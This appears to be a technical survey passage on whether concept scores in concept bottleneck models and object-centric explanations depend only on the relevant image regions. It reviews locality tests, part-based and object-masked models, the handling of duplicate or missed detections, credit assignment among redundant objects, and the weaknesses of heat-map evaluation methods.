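The attention weights a_ij come from a softmax, so they are all above zero. Suppose the "red" part of v is 1 for patches on the van and 0 everywhere else. If a patch on the blue car has 20% of its attention weight on the van, its output contains 0.2 of "red". Later layers may remove or amplify this. Training with CLIPSelf discourages such mixing but cannot rule out influence from outside the object in any particular image.

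### What a crop guarantees

Crop encoding rules out influence from outside the box only if the box stays the same. The detector uses the whole image to place the box, so repainting the van could shift the car's box to include part of the van. It could also lower the detector's confidence in the car until a filter removes the box, and the car's concepts would then disappear from the calculation although the car had not changed. Even with a fixed box, a crop score may reflect the road between the wheels or a pedestrian in front of the door.

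Even if every crop score is local, the label in *Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks* also depends on the whole-image scores.

### Evidence from detectors

Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos showed in *The Elephant in the Room* (2018) that a detector's output can depend strongly on an object's surroundings. They cut an object, such as an elephant, out of one photograph and pasted it at different positions in another, such as a picture of a living room. At some positions, the detector missed the elephant or gave it a different category. It also sometimes changed the category or box of objects that the elephant did not touch, or stopped detecting them.

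A pasted elephant looks unnatural, so these experiments provide little evidence of how often such errors occur in ordinary photographs. They do show that the output for one object can change even when that object's pixels stay the same.

Later work has linked the effect of surroundings to particular concepts. In 2022, Dreyer and colleagues used L-CRP to find background concepts that contributed to a detection, and verified that the detector relied on background features. In 2024, Motzkus and colleagues found detections of people that relied on surfboards and skis. These results concern a detector's categories. A score for "red" or "striped" may be more or less sensitive to the surroundings, so it needs its own test.

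### Testing locality

Locality is the property that a concept score depends only on the part of the image where the concept can be seen. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, turned this idea into a set of tests. If L_j(x) is the region of image x that shows concept j, a local model satisfies:

h_j(x′) = h_j(x) for every image x′ that matches x inside L_j(x)

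To test this, one changes pixels outside the region and measures how much the score changes. Raman and colleagues use three measures, each averaged over the concepts:

- Locality leakage is the largest change in the score that a search can produce by altering pixels outside the region.
- Locality intervention compares the image with other images from the dataset in which the concept has the same true value, and takes the largest difference in score.
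- Locality masking blacks out the region of a different concept and, for comparison, the concept's own region.

The first experiments used simple drawings that had a triangle or a square in each of up to eight places. The shape in one place gave no information about the others, so using the other places could not improve a model's accuracy. All the networks learned to identify the shapes perfectly. Even so, the search changed their scores by at least 0.4 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and by more than 0.9 in networks with seven layers. Early stopping, penalties on large weights and training on altered images did not solve the problem, and no setting combined perfect accuracy with low leakage.

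A worst-case search can exaggerate leakage because it may find patterns that never occur in real images. One seven-layer network had the maximum leakage of 1.000, but blacking out a different shape changed its scores by only 0.052. Blacking out the right shape changed them by 0.500, about as much as in a perfectly local model. In such a model, removing a square should lower "square" from 1 to 0 and leave "triangle" at 0, an average change of 0.5.

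Raman and colleagues ran the masking test on photographs too. For birds, they blacked out the area around a body part. For COCO, they used ten kinds of object and blacked out each object's box. The table shows the average change in a concept's score:

| Images | Model | Concept's own region hidden | Another concept's region hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | Ordinary CBM | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Birds | Label-free CBM | 0.053 | 0.052 |
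| Birds | CEM | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| Birds | ProbCBM | 0.008 | 0.007 |
| COCO | Ordinary CBM | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| COCO | CEM | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| COCO | ProbCBM | 0.024 | 0.008 |

A label-free CBM learns its concepts from a language model and CLIP instead of human labels. A concept embedding model (CEM) represents each concept by a vector as well as a score, and ProbCBM also represents uncertainty.

For birds, hiding the wrong part changed the ordinary CBM's scores almost as much as hiding the right one. In one photograph, the model still gave the tail's colour when the tail was hidden, and Raman and colleagues explain that it inferred the colour from the head or body. The COCO result is more relevant to scenes with several objects. Hiding a different object had about two thirds of the effect of hiding the right one, so these scores depend on their own objects more than the bird scores depend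 on their own parts, but other objects still affect them substantially.

CEM's and ProbCBM's scores barely change even when the concept itself is hidden, so their small numbers do not mean that these models are more local. Raman and colleagues still consider both models promising, partly because they had lower leakage on the drawings (0.724 and 0.635). But masking gives the opposite ranking on the same drawings, where hiding the wrong shape changed CEM's scores by 0.355, compared with 0.052 for the ordinary CBM. Whether a model looks local can therefore depend on the kind of change used to test it.

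### Why correlated concepts cause the problem

A model can predict a concept without using its region if other concepts give it away. Raman and colleagues show this with a bound. Suppose a model already predicts some concepts perfectly, and s clues based on them each indicate the value of a further concept with a probability of at least 1 − α. If each clue is available in at least a share β of the images, some predictor that uses only these clues has an error of at most:

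α + (1 − β)^s

For example, "ladder", "siren" and "hose" might each imply "red" at least 95% of the time, and each might occur in 60% of the images. The bound is then 0.05 + 0.4³ = 0.114, so a model could get "red" right in almost 89% of the images without using colour. The 0.4³ term is valid only if the clues occur independently. Ladders and hoses often occur together, so the true error could be higher.

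The bound is a reason to train on more varied combinations of concepts. When Raman and colleagues trained on half of the available combinations, the intervention measure fell to 0.06 on drawings and to 0.14 on both birds and COCO. On photographs, this measure is only indirect evidence of locality, because the second image shows a different bowl as well as a different kitchen, and either could have changed the "bowl" score.

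### When the surroundings are good evidence

An obvious objection to requiring locality is that it makes models ignore context, which leads to avoidable mistakes. People use context to recognise things that are blurred, small or partly hidden. Suppose a blurred orange disc looks equally like a ball and an orange, so its own pixels justify a "ball" score of 0.5. If the disc is on a football pitch, where 19 out of 20 such discs are balls, 0.95 is the better prediction.

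Raman and colleagues respond that context may make concept scores more accurate, but that a score based on correlations is a less reliable sign that the concept itself is present and is less robust when the surroundings change. They make an exception for concepts that describe the whole image, since no region lies outside them.

Their reply is stronger for explanation than for prediction. If the model is used on the same kinds of scene it was trained on, the score of 0.95 is more accurate. But if a label such as "football match" has a weight of 2 for "pitch" and 3 for "ball", using context raises the contribution of "ball" from 1.5 to 2.85. The extra 1.35 points come from the pitch, which already has its own contribution, but are counted as evidence from the ball. A user who checked the disc would not find that evidence there.

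The formal definition is also less strict than the reply. Raman and colleagues define a concept's region as the smallest set of pixels needed to predict the concept fully. For a blurred ball, this set may include some of the pitch, so using the pitch would not violate locality. But in their tests on photographs, the region is an annotated box or an area around a body part, and it does not grow when the object is blurred. Some of the effect of hiding other objects in COCO may therefore come from legitimate use of context. This defence does not apply to the bird's tail, which was clearly visible before it was blacked out.

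A model could keep the benefit of context by reporting two scores, such as 0.5 from the disc alone and 0.95 with its surroundings. The difference would show how much of the evidence lies outside the object.

### Training concepts to use the right region

One way to make concepts more local is to penalise a model for using the wrong places. Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model*, do this without human concept labels. Their model, LCBM, learns as follows:

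1. Divide the image into patches and use CLIP to score every concept for every patch.
2. Learn a prototype for each concept, which is a vector that should resemble the features of patches showing that concept. The CLIP scores determine which prototypes to consider for each patch.
3. Compute how much each place in the image influences each concept score.
4. Train the network to make this map of influence match the map of similarity to the prototype.

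Jeon and colleagues tested this by drawing a Grad-CAM map for each concept and checking whether its most active area included the annotated part. They also blacked out the part and measured how much of the concept's score remained. The table compares LCBM with VLG-CBM, an earlier model that learns its concepts using a detector's boxes.

| Images | Model | Label accuracy | Map includes the part | Score left after hiding the part |
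|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | VLG-CBM | 76.5% | 53.8% | 90.4% |
| Birds | LCBM | 75.2% | 72.4% | 79.3% |
| Animals | VLG-CBM | 84.2% | 54.8% | 98.7% |
| Animals | LCBM | 83.6% | 82.4% | 88.4% |
| Cars | VLG-CBM | 81.3% | 20.9% | 91.3% |
| Cars | LCBM | 79.3% | 71.6% | 82.1% |
| Skin disease | VLG-CBM | 51.7% | 64.8% | 88.7% |
| Skin disease | LCBM | 50.2% | 84.6% | 65.8% |

VLG-CBM's results show a risk for object-based explanations, because a box can confirm that a concept is present without making the model use the region inside it. VLG-CBM's concepts had boxes during training, but its maps often missed the right part, and its scores hardly changed when that part was removed.

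LCBM's maps are much better, but the third step of its training uses almost the same formula as Grad-CAM, so the map test measures something close to what the model was trained to optimise. The maps also highlight larger areas. On birds, they covered 51% of the part's box, compared with 38% for a label-free CBM, but the IoU was only slightly higher, at 30% compared with 28%.

Hiding the part is a more independent test, and its results are more modest. LCBM relies on the right region more than earlier models do, but with that region hidden it kept 79% of its score on birds and 88% on other animals.

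### Removing evidence from other objects

*Rounded or Streamlined Head?* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses evidence that comes from the wrong object. A concept such as a streamlined head can describe either a fish or a person, so in a photograph of an angler holding a fish, the angler's head might raise the fish's score. The paper's object-aware CBM (OA-CBM) computes a map for each concept and a mask of the foreground object. It multiplies the two to remove evidence outside the mask, then reduces the result to a concept score.

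The supplement to *Rounded or Streamlined Head?* reports how well the maps match the correct parts. The measure is IoU, combined over categories that were in the training data and categories that were not:

| What the model receives besides the image | Animals, vehicles and bottles | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| Correct object mask and category | 51.4% | 33.9% |
| Correct object mask only | 37.0% | 24.7% |
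| Neither | 35.7% | 20.8% |

Replacing the correct mask with the model's own lowers the score by only 1.3 points on the first dataset and 3.9 on birds, so finding the object is not the main difficulty. Withholding the category lowers the score more, which suggests that the harder step is matching a detailed description to the right part.

The mask removes cells outside the object but cannot remove information that reached the remaining cells before masking. OA-CBM uses a CLIP vision transformer, so patches on the fish may contain information about the angler. Its mask also separates the foreground from everything else, which does not by itself separate two fish.

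### Tying each concept to a body part

*Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention* (Ramachandram, 2026) restricts most concepts to one part of the object. The model has 12 queries, one for each body part of a bird, such as the beak or the wing. Each query attends to the patches of a fixed vision transformer, DINOv3, and produces one vector. Of the 312 concepts, 293 must use the vector for their own part, so all wing concepts use the wing vector. The other 19 concern size and shape, and use a separate vector for the whole bird.

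Before the softmax, query p gives patch n the value:

q_p·k_n/√d + log(g_n + ε) − |position_n − μ_p|²/(2σ_p²)

The first term measures how well the patch matches the query. In the second term, g_n estimates whether the patch is on the bird, and ε is a small constant that keeps the logarithm finite. The third term favours patches near the part's expected position μ_p. If σ_p is 5, a patch 5 steps away keeps 61% of the weight it would otherwise have, and one 10 steps away keeps 14%.

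The expected positions alone did not make the queries find the right parts. Ramachandram therefore added a training term that pulls each query's centre of attention towards an annotated point on the part, and varied the number of images with such points:

| Annotated images | Species accuracy | Attention on the right part |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.4% | 8.0% |
| About 27 | 88.5% | 52.8% |
| About 54 | 88.7% | 60.1% |
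| About 539 | 88.8% | 67.0% |
| All 5,394 | 88.9% | 70.4% |

The last column gives the share of parts for which the patch with the most attention was within one patch of the annotated point. Annotating a few dozen images achieves most of the improvement, so this remedy takes little annotation work for birds. The model in the first row named 86.4% of the birds correctly even though its attention was almost always in the wrong place, so species accuracy is a poor measure of locality.

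Ramachandram calls the link between concepts and parts a structural guarantee, because a wing concept cannot use the beak's vector. The guarantee covers only the vectors. DINOv3's attention layers mix information among patches before the queries use them, so a patch on the wing may contain information about the beak. Testing this would require hiding the beak in the image and measuring the change in the wing's scores.

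The concept scores may also contain information beyond the concepts they are named after. Species accuracy fell from 89.0% with joint training to 77.1% when Ramachandram trained the concepts first and kept them fixed while training the classifier. Ramachandram attributes the difference to species information that joint training encodes in the exact size of the scores.

### Where the accuracy on birds comes from

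Saralajew and colleagues investigated how much of a CBM's accuracy could come from its named concepts. They used CUB, the bird photographs from Koh and colleagues' experiments, which are also the source of the bird results in this section. A classifier given only the human annotations of each image's concepts identified the correct species 37.5% of the time, while their ordinary CBM reached 72.6%. The annotations contain errors and omit some visible details, so 37.5% is not a strict upper limit on the accuracy the concepts could provide, but the gap is large enough to need explaining.

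To find the source of the extra accuracy, they varied how much of the image each concept could use. BagNet is a convolutional network in which each cell depends only on a small patch. The model compares every cell with a vector for the concept and takes the highest similarity as the concept's score, so it is always possible to say which patch produced the score. After training only on concepts, Saralajew and colleagues fixed the scores and trained a linear classifier to predict the species from them:

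| Network | Window for each cell | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Most or all of the image | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| BagNet-33 | 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| BagNet-17 | 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| BagNet-9 | 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

With windows of 33 pixels, species accuracy falls close to what the human annotations support, so most of the extra species information in ResNet-50's scores seems to come from outside a small patch. The smallest windows also make the concepts less accurate, since a patch of 9 pixels is too small to show a wing pattern. Saralajew and colleagues caution that changing the network may change more than the window size.

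All the models in this table received a crop of the bird. Cropping removed everything outside the box, but the score for the wing could still depend on the head.

In Raman and colleagues' drawings, leakage stayed high in deep networks even when they held the receptive field size constant, so they attributed the leakage to depth. The two findings are compatible because depth can affect how strongly a network uses distant pixels within its receptive field, while a small enough receptive field excludes those pixels completely.

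### Local evidence from the wrong part

A model with a small window can still use the wrong patch. Saralajew and colleagues checked whether BagNet-33's highest response for a concept was close to the annotated body part. With Koh and colleagues' labels, which are the same for every bird of a species, it was for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts. The head is the best clue to the species, and the species determines every label, so the model can predict the colour of the belly from the head.

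With separate labels for each image, 59% of head concepts and 46% of body concepts were in the right place, but only 8% of tail concepts and 4% of leg concepts were. Better labels made the model rely less on the head but did not solve the problem for small parts.

Blurring the parts confirmed this result. With the species-level labels, blurring the head lowered the scores of head concepts by 0.755 on average, on a scale from −1 to 1. Blurring any other part lowered the scores of that part's concepts by only 0.135.

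For a CEM, blurring the relevant part lowered the concept score by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, but changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases. Comparing the concept scores before and after blurring would show almost no reason for the new prediction. Corrections may fail for a similar reason. If the "curved beak" score tracks the species, a user who corrects it after examining the beak changes a number that the label predictor doesn't use as a measure of beak shape.

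Saralajew and colleagues do not conclude that all such information is harmful. They cite Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga's argument that some leakage can be necessary when the list of concepts is incomplete. They argue that researchers should find out where the extra accuracy comes from before crediting it to the concepts.

### From single birds to several objects

Ramachandram tested models only on CUB, as did Saralajew and colleagues, and each CUB photograph is centred on one bird. Ramachandram says that the part-based method works best with a single object in a fairly standard pose and would need changes to handle scenes with several objects. The tests of LCBM and OA-CBM also used pictures with one labelled subject each, such as an animal, a car or a skin lesion. Of the photograph results in this section, only Raman and colleagues' COCO test measures how one object affects another's concept score,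 and it uses scores for the whole image, not for individual boxes.

A score computed from a box can be tested on Image Q by repainting the red van green, keeping the blue car's pixels and box unchanged, and measuring the change in the car's "red" score. Any decrease is the part of the score that came from the van. The change must be zero for a crop that excludes the van, but it may be nonzero for RoI-aligned features from a transformer. Repeating the test with the detector choosing the box again for each version of the image would also measure how much the van affects the score by changing the box's position.

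## Missed, duplicated and redundant objects

An explanation can fail because the list of objects is wrong, even if every concept score comes from the right pixels. The detector may miss an object, draw two boxes around one object or draw one box around two. A correct list can still contain two objects that supply the same evidence, and there is more than one way to divide the credit between them.

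### Labels that depend on absence

An explanation through objects can name only the objects that the detector found. This is a particular problem for labels that depend on absence, such as COCOLogic's "Empty Seat", which requires a couch or chair and no person. Suppose a linear predictor for this class has a constant of −1, a weight of 3 for "chair" and a weight of −4 for "person", and answers "yes" above zero:

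| Photograph | "Chair" | "Person" | Class score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chair, no person | 0.9 | 0 | 1.7 | Yes |
| Chair and a detected person | 0.9 | 0.8 | −1.5 | No |
| Chair and a missed person | 0.9 | 0 | 1.7 | Yes |

The first and last photographs get the same explanation, that the chair contributed 2.7 points. This explanation leaves out people, although the answer depends on their absence.

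Measuring each contribution against the average training image partly solves this problem. If the average "person" score is 0.5, a score of 0 contributes −4 × (0 − 0.5) = 2 points. The explanation can then include "no person found", but there is no box to show, and the contribution is the same 2 points if the detector missed a person. The whole-image scores in *Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks* may still reflect a person the detector missed, but they can easily miss small people too.

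How often "no person found" is wrong depends on the detector and on the share of photographs that contain people. COCOLogic has 8,252 photographs of seats with people and 4,954 of seats without. If a detector never reports a person who is not there but misses everyone in 5% of the photographs with people, about 413 of its "no person found" results are wrong, or 8% of the total. If it misses everyone in 20% of the photographs with people, the share of wrong results rises to 25%.

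The method of Mikriukov and colleagues can use a box that the detector discarded to explain a missed person, but only if the user already knows the person is there. For a label such as "Empty Seat", the software could instead report the highest-confidence "person" box it rejected. A rejected box with a confidence of 0.19, just below a cut-off of 0.2, would give the user a reason to check the image again.

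### Two boxes on one car

Suppose one box covers a whole car and is 160 pixels wide and 80 high. A second box covers only the front of the car and is 78 pixels wide and 80 high. The second box lies entirely inside the first, but their IoU is 78/160 = 0.49, so a filter with an IoU threshold of 0.5 keeps both.

Suppose the crop of the whole car scores 0.5 on "red" and 0.6 on "car", and the crop of the front scores 0.4 and 0.5. With weights of 2 for "red" and 3 for "car", and leaving out the constant and the whole-image scores, the second box has these effects:

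| Rule | "Red" and "car", one box | "Red" and "car", two boxes | Class score, one box | Class score, two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.5 and 0.6 | 0.9 and 1.1 | 2.8 | 5.1 |
| Count | 1 and 1 | 2 and 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Max | 0.5 and 0.6 | 0.5 and 0.6 | 2.8 | 2.8 |

Under sum, the car gets almost twice as much credit as it should. Under count, one car with two boxes looks the same as two cars. Max is unaffected here, but a duplicate can raise it, for example if the crop of the front scores higher on "headlight" than the crop of the whole car. A duplicate also takes up one of the limited places in the list, so it may push out a different object.

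A stricter filter would remove more duplicates, but it would also delete more real objects that are close together. If the filter keeps only one box for a red car and a blue van, their concepts end up in one list. The model's object count is then one instead of two, and the list no longer shows which vehicle is red.

### Slots that split or share an object

Slot models can also split one object or combine two, without using any boxes. Chatzisavvas, Rigas and colleagues (2026), in *When Slots Compete*, address splitting by merging slots that attend to the same place. They measure the overlap of two slots with a version of IoU for attention:

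overlap = Σ_n p_n·q_n / Σ_n (p_n + q_n − p_n·q_n)

Here p_n and q_n are the two slots' shares of cell n. Suppose a car covers ten cells, and one slot has a share of 0.5 in each cell and another has 0.4. If neither slot attends to anything else, their overlap is 2/7 ≈ 0.29. The shares in a cell cannot add up to more than 1, so the maximum overlap is 1/3, which two slots reach when they split every cell equally. A threshold of 0.5 would therefore never merge two slots. Chatzisavvas and colleagues estimate the threshold from the overlaps observed in each dataset.

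The method then works as follows:

1. Find the two slots with the greatest overlap.
2. If the overlap is above the threshold, replace them with their average, weighted by total attention. In the example the totals are 5 and 4, so the new slot is 5/9 of the first plus 4/9 of the second.
3. Add their attention maps together.
4. Repeat until no overlap exceeds the threshold.

Chatzisavvas and colleagues tested this with DINOSAUR on PASCAL VOC. For each annotated object, they took the IoU of the slot that covered it best. The average was 44.0% without merging, 46.0% when they merged slots only after training, and 47.8% when they also merged them during training. A small classifier on top of the slots named 77.0% of objects correctly with merging and 74.3% without it. In one photograph, the original model put two people and part of a boat in the same slot. The model trained with merging gave each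 person a separate slot.

An average IoU of 47.8% still means that many slots fit their objects poorly. The rule also cannot merge slots that split an object without overlapping, such as one that covers the front half of a car and another that covers the rear half.

Splitting an object across slots also makes it harder to test an explanation. When Chatzisavvas and colleagues deleted an object's slot to remove the object from rendered scenes, parts of it remained because other slots also described them. Setting one slot's concepts to zero may therefore have much less effect than removing the whole object would.

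Chatzisavvas and colleagues also warn against the adjusted Rand index for foreground pixels, which Locatello and colleagues used to evaluate the original slot method. The index favours models that put too much into one slot. On one set of rendered scenes, merging doubled the score from 32 to 64. Chatzisavvas and colleagues considered the index misleading and left it out of their main comparisons.

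### Credit for two dogs

Suppose a photograph shows two dogs, and the detector finds both. Dog A scores 0.9 on "dog" and dog B scores 0.8. The model combines the scores with max, so the image's "dog" score is 0.9. The table compares three ways to assign credit under max with the credit under sum:

| Way of assigning credit | Dog A | Dog B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max, highest score takes all | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
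| Max, remove one dog at a time | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Max, Shapley values | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Sum | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.7 |

The first two rows differ because dog B's score replaces dog A's when dog A is removed, as with the two red cars under OCB's max rule. Removing both dogs would lower the score to zero, but a user who saw only the second row might conclude that the dogs hardly matter.

Shapley values, from game theory, average each object's contribution over every order in which the objects could be added. If A comes first, it adds 0.9 and B then adds nothing. If B comes first, it adds 0.8 and A then adds 0.1. The averages are (0.9 + 0.1)/2 = 0.5 for A and (0 + 0.8)/2 = 0.4 for B.

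Max allows a shortcut for larger groups. If a third dog scores 0.7, all three dogs share the first 0.7 equally, A and B share the next 0.1 equally, and A alone gets the last 0.1. This gives about 0.38 for A, 0.28 for B and 0.23 for the third dog.

Each method measures something different, so none of these results is simply wrong. "Highest score takes all" identifies the box that supplied the number the predictor used. Removing one dog at a time predicts what would happen if only that dog left. Shapley values divide the whole score among the dogs and give equal credit to dogs with equal scores. The last row describes a different model, which sums the scores, so a second dog raises the total. For that model, removing one dog at a time and Shapley values both give 0.9 and 0.8.

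Duplicates make the choice more important. If the two boxes show the same dog, removing one box at a time makes the dog appear to contribute at most 0.1, although the image would have no "dog" score without it. The Shapley values of the two boxes add up to the right total for that dog, but a user would add them only after noticing that both boxes show the same animal.

### Every instance or just enough of them

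Heat maps for classifiers raise the same question. Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, distinguish sensitivity from sufficiency. A sensitivity map shows where a change would affect the output. Their method, SEAMS, looks for a small set of pixels that is enough to preserve the output:

1. Start with a mask that sets how much of each pixel to keep.
2. Fill the hidden areas with a mixture of a blurred copy and a heavily distorted copy of the same image.
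3. Run the classifier on the result and measure the squared difference from the original output.
4. Adjust the mask to reduce this difference plus 2α, where α is roughly the share of the image that the mask keeps.

Trędowicz and colleagues found that sensitivity maps marked every instance in pictures of a basket of strawberries or a row of monitors, while SEAMS marked one or a few. They argue that SEAMS is behaving correctly, because one strawberry is enough for the label. Their evidence is 14 example images, so it doesn't show how often the methods differ in this way.

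In the two-dog example, SEAMS might keep only the dog that gets no credit when we remove one dog at a time. Suppose dog A fills 10% of the picture and dog B fills 5%, and the mask can keep only whole dogs. Keeping A preserves the score of 0.9 exactly and gives a loss of 2 × 0.10 = 0.20. Keeping B changes the score to 0.8 and gives a loss of 0.1² + 2 × 0.05 = 0.11, so the mask would show only dog B. A viewer who took the mask for a map of importance would wrongly conclude that dog A doesn't matter.

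Sensitivity maps can also miss instances, depending partly on how the network combines its evidence. If it takes the maximum over the image, a small change to dog B has no effect, so a gradient map would mark only dog A. If it averages instead, both dogs affect the output.

Trędowicz and colleagues caution that a SEAMS mask is sufficient only in combination with whatever fills the hidden area. Blurring the hidden strawberries, for example, leaves red patches that may help preserve the label. The mask also depends on the classifier. Masks from repeated runs on one network had an average IoU of about 0.6, compared with 0.13 for masks from two different networks.

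### Rewarding heat inside the box

Explanations of single objects are hard to test because nobody knows in advance which pixels the model used. Many tests use the annotated object as a substitute. In a stricter form of the pointing game, a map scores a hit only if its brightest point lies inside the box of the object being explained, so a map meant to explain one dog would miss if it peaked on another. The related energy-based pointing game measures what share of the map's heat lies inside the box.

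Both tests assume that the model's evidence comes from the object. Suppose a detector takes 60% of its evidence for a train from the train and 40% from the tracks. An accurate map scores 60% on the energy test, while a false map with all its heat on the train scores 100%. If the most important spot is on the tracks, the accurate map also fails the pointing game.

Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues (2022) give a real example in *What You See is What You Classify*, where they trained a second network to produce a mask for each class that a classifier recognises. For one photograph of a train, their mask included the tracks, as did the maps from the other methods they tried. They attribute this to the classifier's training images, most of which show trains on tracks. Hiding the tracks and running the classifier again would directly test whether it relies on them.

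Stalder and colleagues also scored their masks against outlines of the objects. They acknowledge that this assumes a good explanation covers the whole object, although a classifier may need only the face to recognize a person. A high score can also mean little, because most pixels are background. On COCO, an empty mask used as a baseline agreed with the outlines on 70.4% of pixels, more than any of the six methods they compared did with either classifier.

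Tests that use people's attention have the same weakness. *GLIMPSE* (2025), which explains models that take images and text, warns that such tests can penalise a method for correctly following the model's mistakes.

The preference for compact heatmaps can also affect training. *EIVE* (Xiang, Li and Dai, 2026) computes a map for each detected object from the attention in a transformer-based detector, without gradients or repeated runs. It also offers extra training that concentrates this attention, and reports that this improves both the maps and the detections. But the detector's encoder mixes information across the image before this attention step, so compact attention on a train does not prove that the detector ignores the tracks.

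### Deleting and restoring pixels

Deletion and insertion tests check a map against the model instead of an annotation. The deletion test hides pixels from most to least important and records the score after each step. A good map should make the score fall quickly, so a smaller area under the curve is better. The insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and restores pixels in the same order, and a larger area is better. For a detection, the score can be the category score of the best-matching box or that box's IoU with the original box.

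These tests do not penalise an accurate map for marking the background, because if the detector needs the tracks, hiding them early lowers the score. But redundancy makes the insertion and deletion tests disagree. When the score is the maximum over the two dogs, restoring dog A alone brings it to its full 0.9, while hiding dog A lowers it only to 0.8. A map that marks only one dog therefore does well at insertion and badly at deletion.

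Some papers reverse the usual deletion test and remove the least important pixels first, so a higher score is better. Trędowicz and colleagues use the usual order in one experiment and the reversed order in another. Readers comparing numbers between papers need to check which version each one uses.

A score should also be compared with a baseline. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) compared heat maps with a random order of pixels on a dataset of semiconductor wafers, using deletion area, where lower is better. For one convolutional network, the area was 0.544 with the heat map and 0.508 with the random order, so the map did worse than chance. For a small vision transformer, the figures were 0.221 and 0.480, which is much stronger evidence that the map is useful.

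Deletion curves can also be misleading when models are very confident. *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026), which studies models that recognise faked images, found that scores close to 1 compressed the curves and could reverse the ranking of the models. Its alternative test, which also suits objects, divides the image into an 8-by-8 grid, hides one square at a time, and checks whether the squares with the most heat also have the largest effects.

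*Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) applies a similar test to a classifier that divides its class score among parts of the image. The contributions add up exactly to the class score, but the paper notes that this is true of any linear last step. It therefore removes each part from the image and compares the effect with the contribution assigned to that part. OCB's credits under sum need the same check, because hiding a car in the photograph may also change the van's box and the whole-image scores.

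Hiding one object at a time is a poor test of Shapley values when objects are redundant. The two dogs have Shapley values of 0.5 and 0.4, but hiding each dog separately lowers the score by only 0.1 and 0. Testing those values requires hiding every combination of objects, which means 4 versions of the image for two objects and 1,024 for ten. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) discusses conflicts between tests more generally. It describes tests by which comparisons they make, how they assess each comparison and how they combine the results. Tests that differ in these choices can rank the same explanations differently.

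### Randomising the model

A heat map can look convincing even if it hardly depends on the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two checks in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. The first replaces the model's learned weights with random values, and the second trains the model on randomly shuffled labels. The map should change in both cases. Some popular methods failed, and the paper compares them to edge detectors, which outline whatever is in a picture without using a model.

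Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, extended the checks to detectors. They tested four gradient-based methods on Faster R-CNN, SSD and EfficientDet-D0, using 15 COCO images and explaining both categories and box coordinates. When they measured how similar the maps were before and after randomising the weights, they concluded that every method passed. They also scored the maps by eye, with higher scores for maps that changed in the right ways:

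| Detector | Guided backpropagation, two versions | Integrated gradients, two versions |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

Padmanabhan and colleagues infer that the choice of detector matters more than the choice of explanation method. With random weights, Faster R-CNN's maps often showed a checkerboard pattern unrelated to the image. Their conclusion that only EfficientDet-D0 passes both checks goes further than their experiments, because they ran the shuffled-label check only on SSD, where no method failed it.

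One of their visual criteria is useful for scenes with several objects. A randomised detector contains no learned information about any particular object, so a map that still highlights only the chosen object is suspicious. For the trained detector, they expect the highlighting to stay on that object unless the surroundings mislead the detector.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that some failures may come from the test images rather than the methods. If an image contains only one object, a trained model and a random one may both respond to it, and their maps will look alike. Padmanabhan and colleagues report that some methods that failed the original check passed Yona and Greenfeld's version, which used images with several objects or parts of objects.

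Passing the check is only a minimum requirement. SEAMS passes comfortably, since its masks for trained and randomised networks had an average IoU of 0.04. But passing doesn't help a user choose between a map of one dog and a map of both.

### Measuring effects outside the target

Sakib, Aranya and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*, measure effects inside and outside the target separately. They explain segmentation models, which assign a category to every pixel. Their starting point is s, the average probability of the target category inside its annotated area. They then run two tests:

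1. Hide the 20% of pixels inside the area that have the most heat. The target drop is (s − s_in)/s, where s_in is the new average.
2. Hide the 20% of pixels outside the area that have the most heat. The off-target drop is (s − s_out)/s, where s_out is the new average.

The leakage score is the off-target drop divided by the target drop, and lower is better. Suppose s is 0.8 for a train, and hiding the hottest pixels on the train lowers it to 0.4. The target drop, as a fraction of the original s, is then 0.5. If the hottest pixels outside the train are on the tracks, and hiding them lowers s to 0.56, the off-target drop is 0.3 and the leakage score is 0.6.

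Suppose a second map is identical on the train but puts its outside heat on the sky. Hiding the sky leaves s at 0.8, so the leakage score is 0. The second map gets the better score because it misses the tracks that the model uses. Sakib and colleagues describe a large off-target drop as undesired. It may well be undesirable in the model, but it is not necessarily an error in the explanation, and the same is true of the heat on neighbouring objects in ODAM's maps.

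The off-target results also vary greatly between models. For one gradient method on PASCAL VOC, the average size of the off-target drop was about 2.57 with one network and 0.27 and 0.12 with two others. A probability cannot fall by more than 100%, so an average of 2.57 must include images in which hiding outside pixels raised the target's probability, which the measure counts in the same way as a loss.

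Sakib and colleagues got the best target drops and the smallest off-target effects with a method that hides squares of the image and maps how much s falls. This method has an advantage because the benchmark does something similar. Their own method, which combines such a map with gradients, produced larger target drops than the gradient methods alone in every run.

The benchmark treats all pixels of one category as a single target, so when an image contains two dogs, heat on the wrong dog does not count as leakage. The same calculation would work with the outline of a single dog. To avoid penalising accurate maps, the test could compare the heat outside that outline with the effect of hiding the area it covers. Heat on the second dog would then count as an error only if hiding that dog left the first dog's score unchanged.
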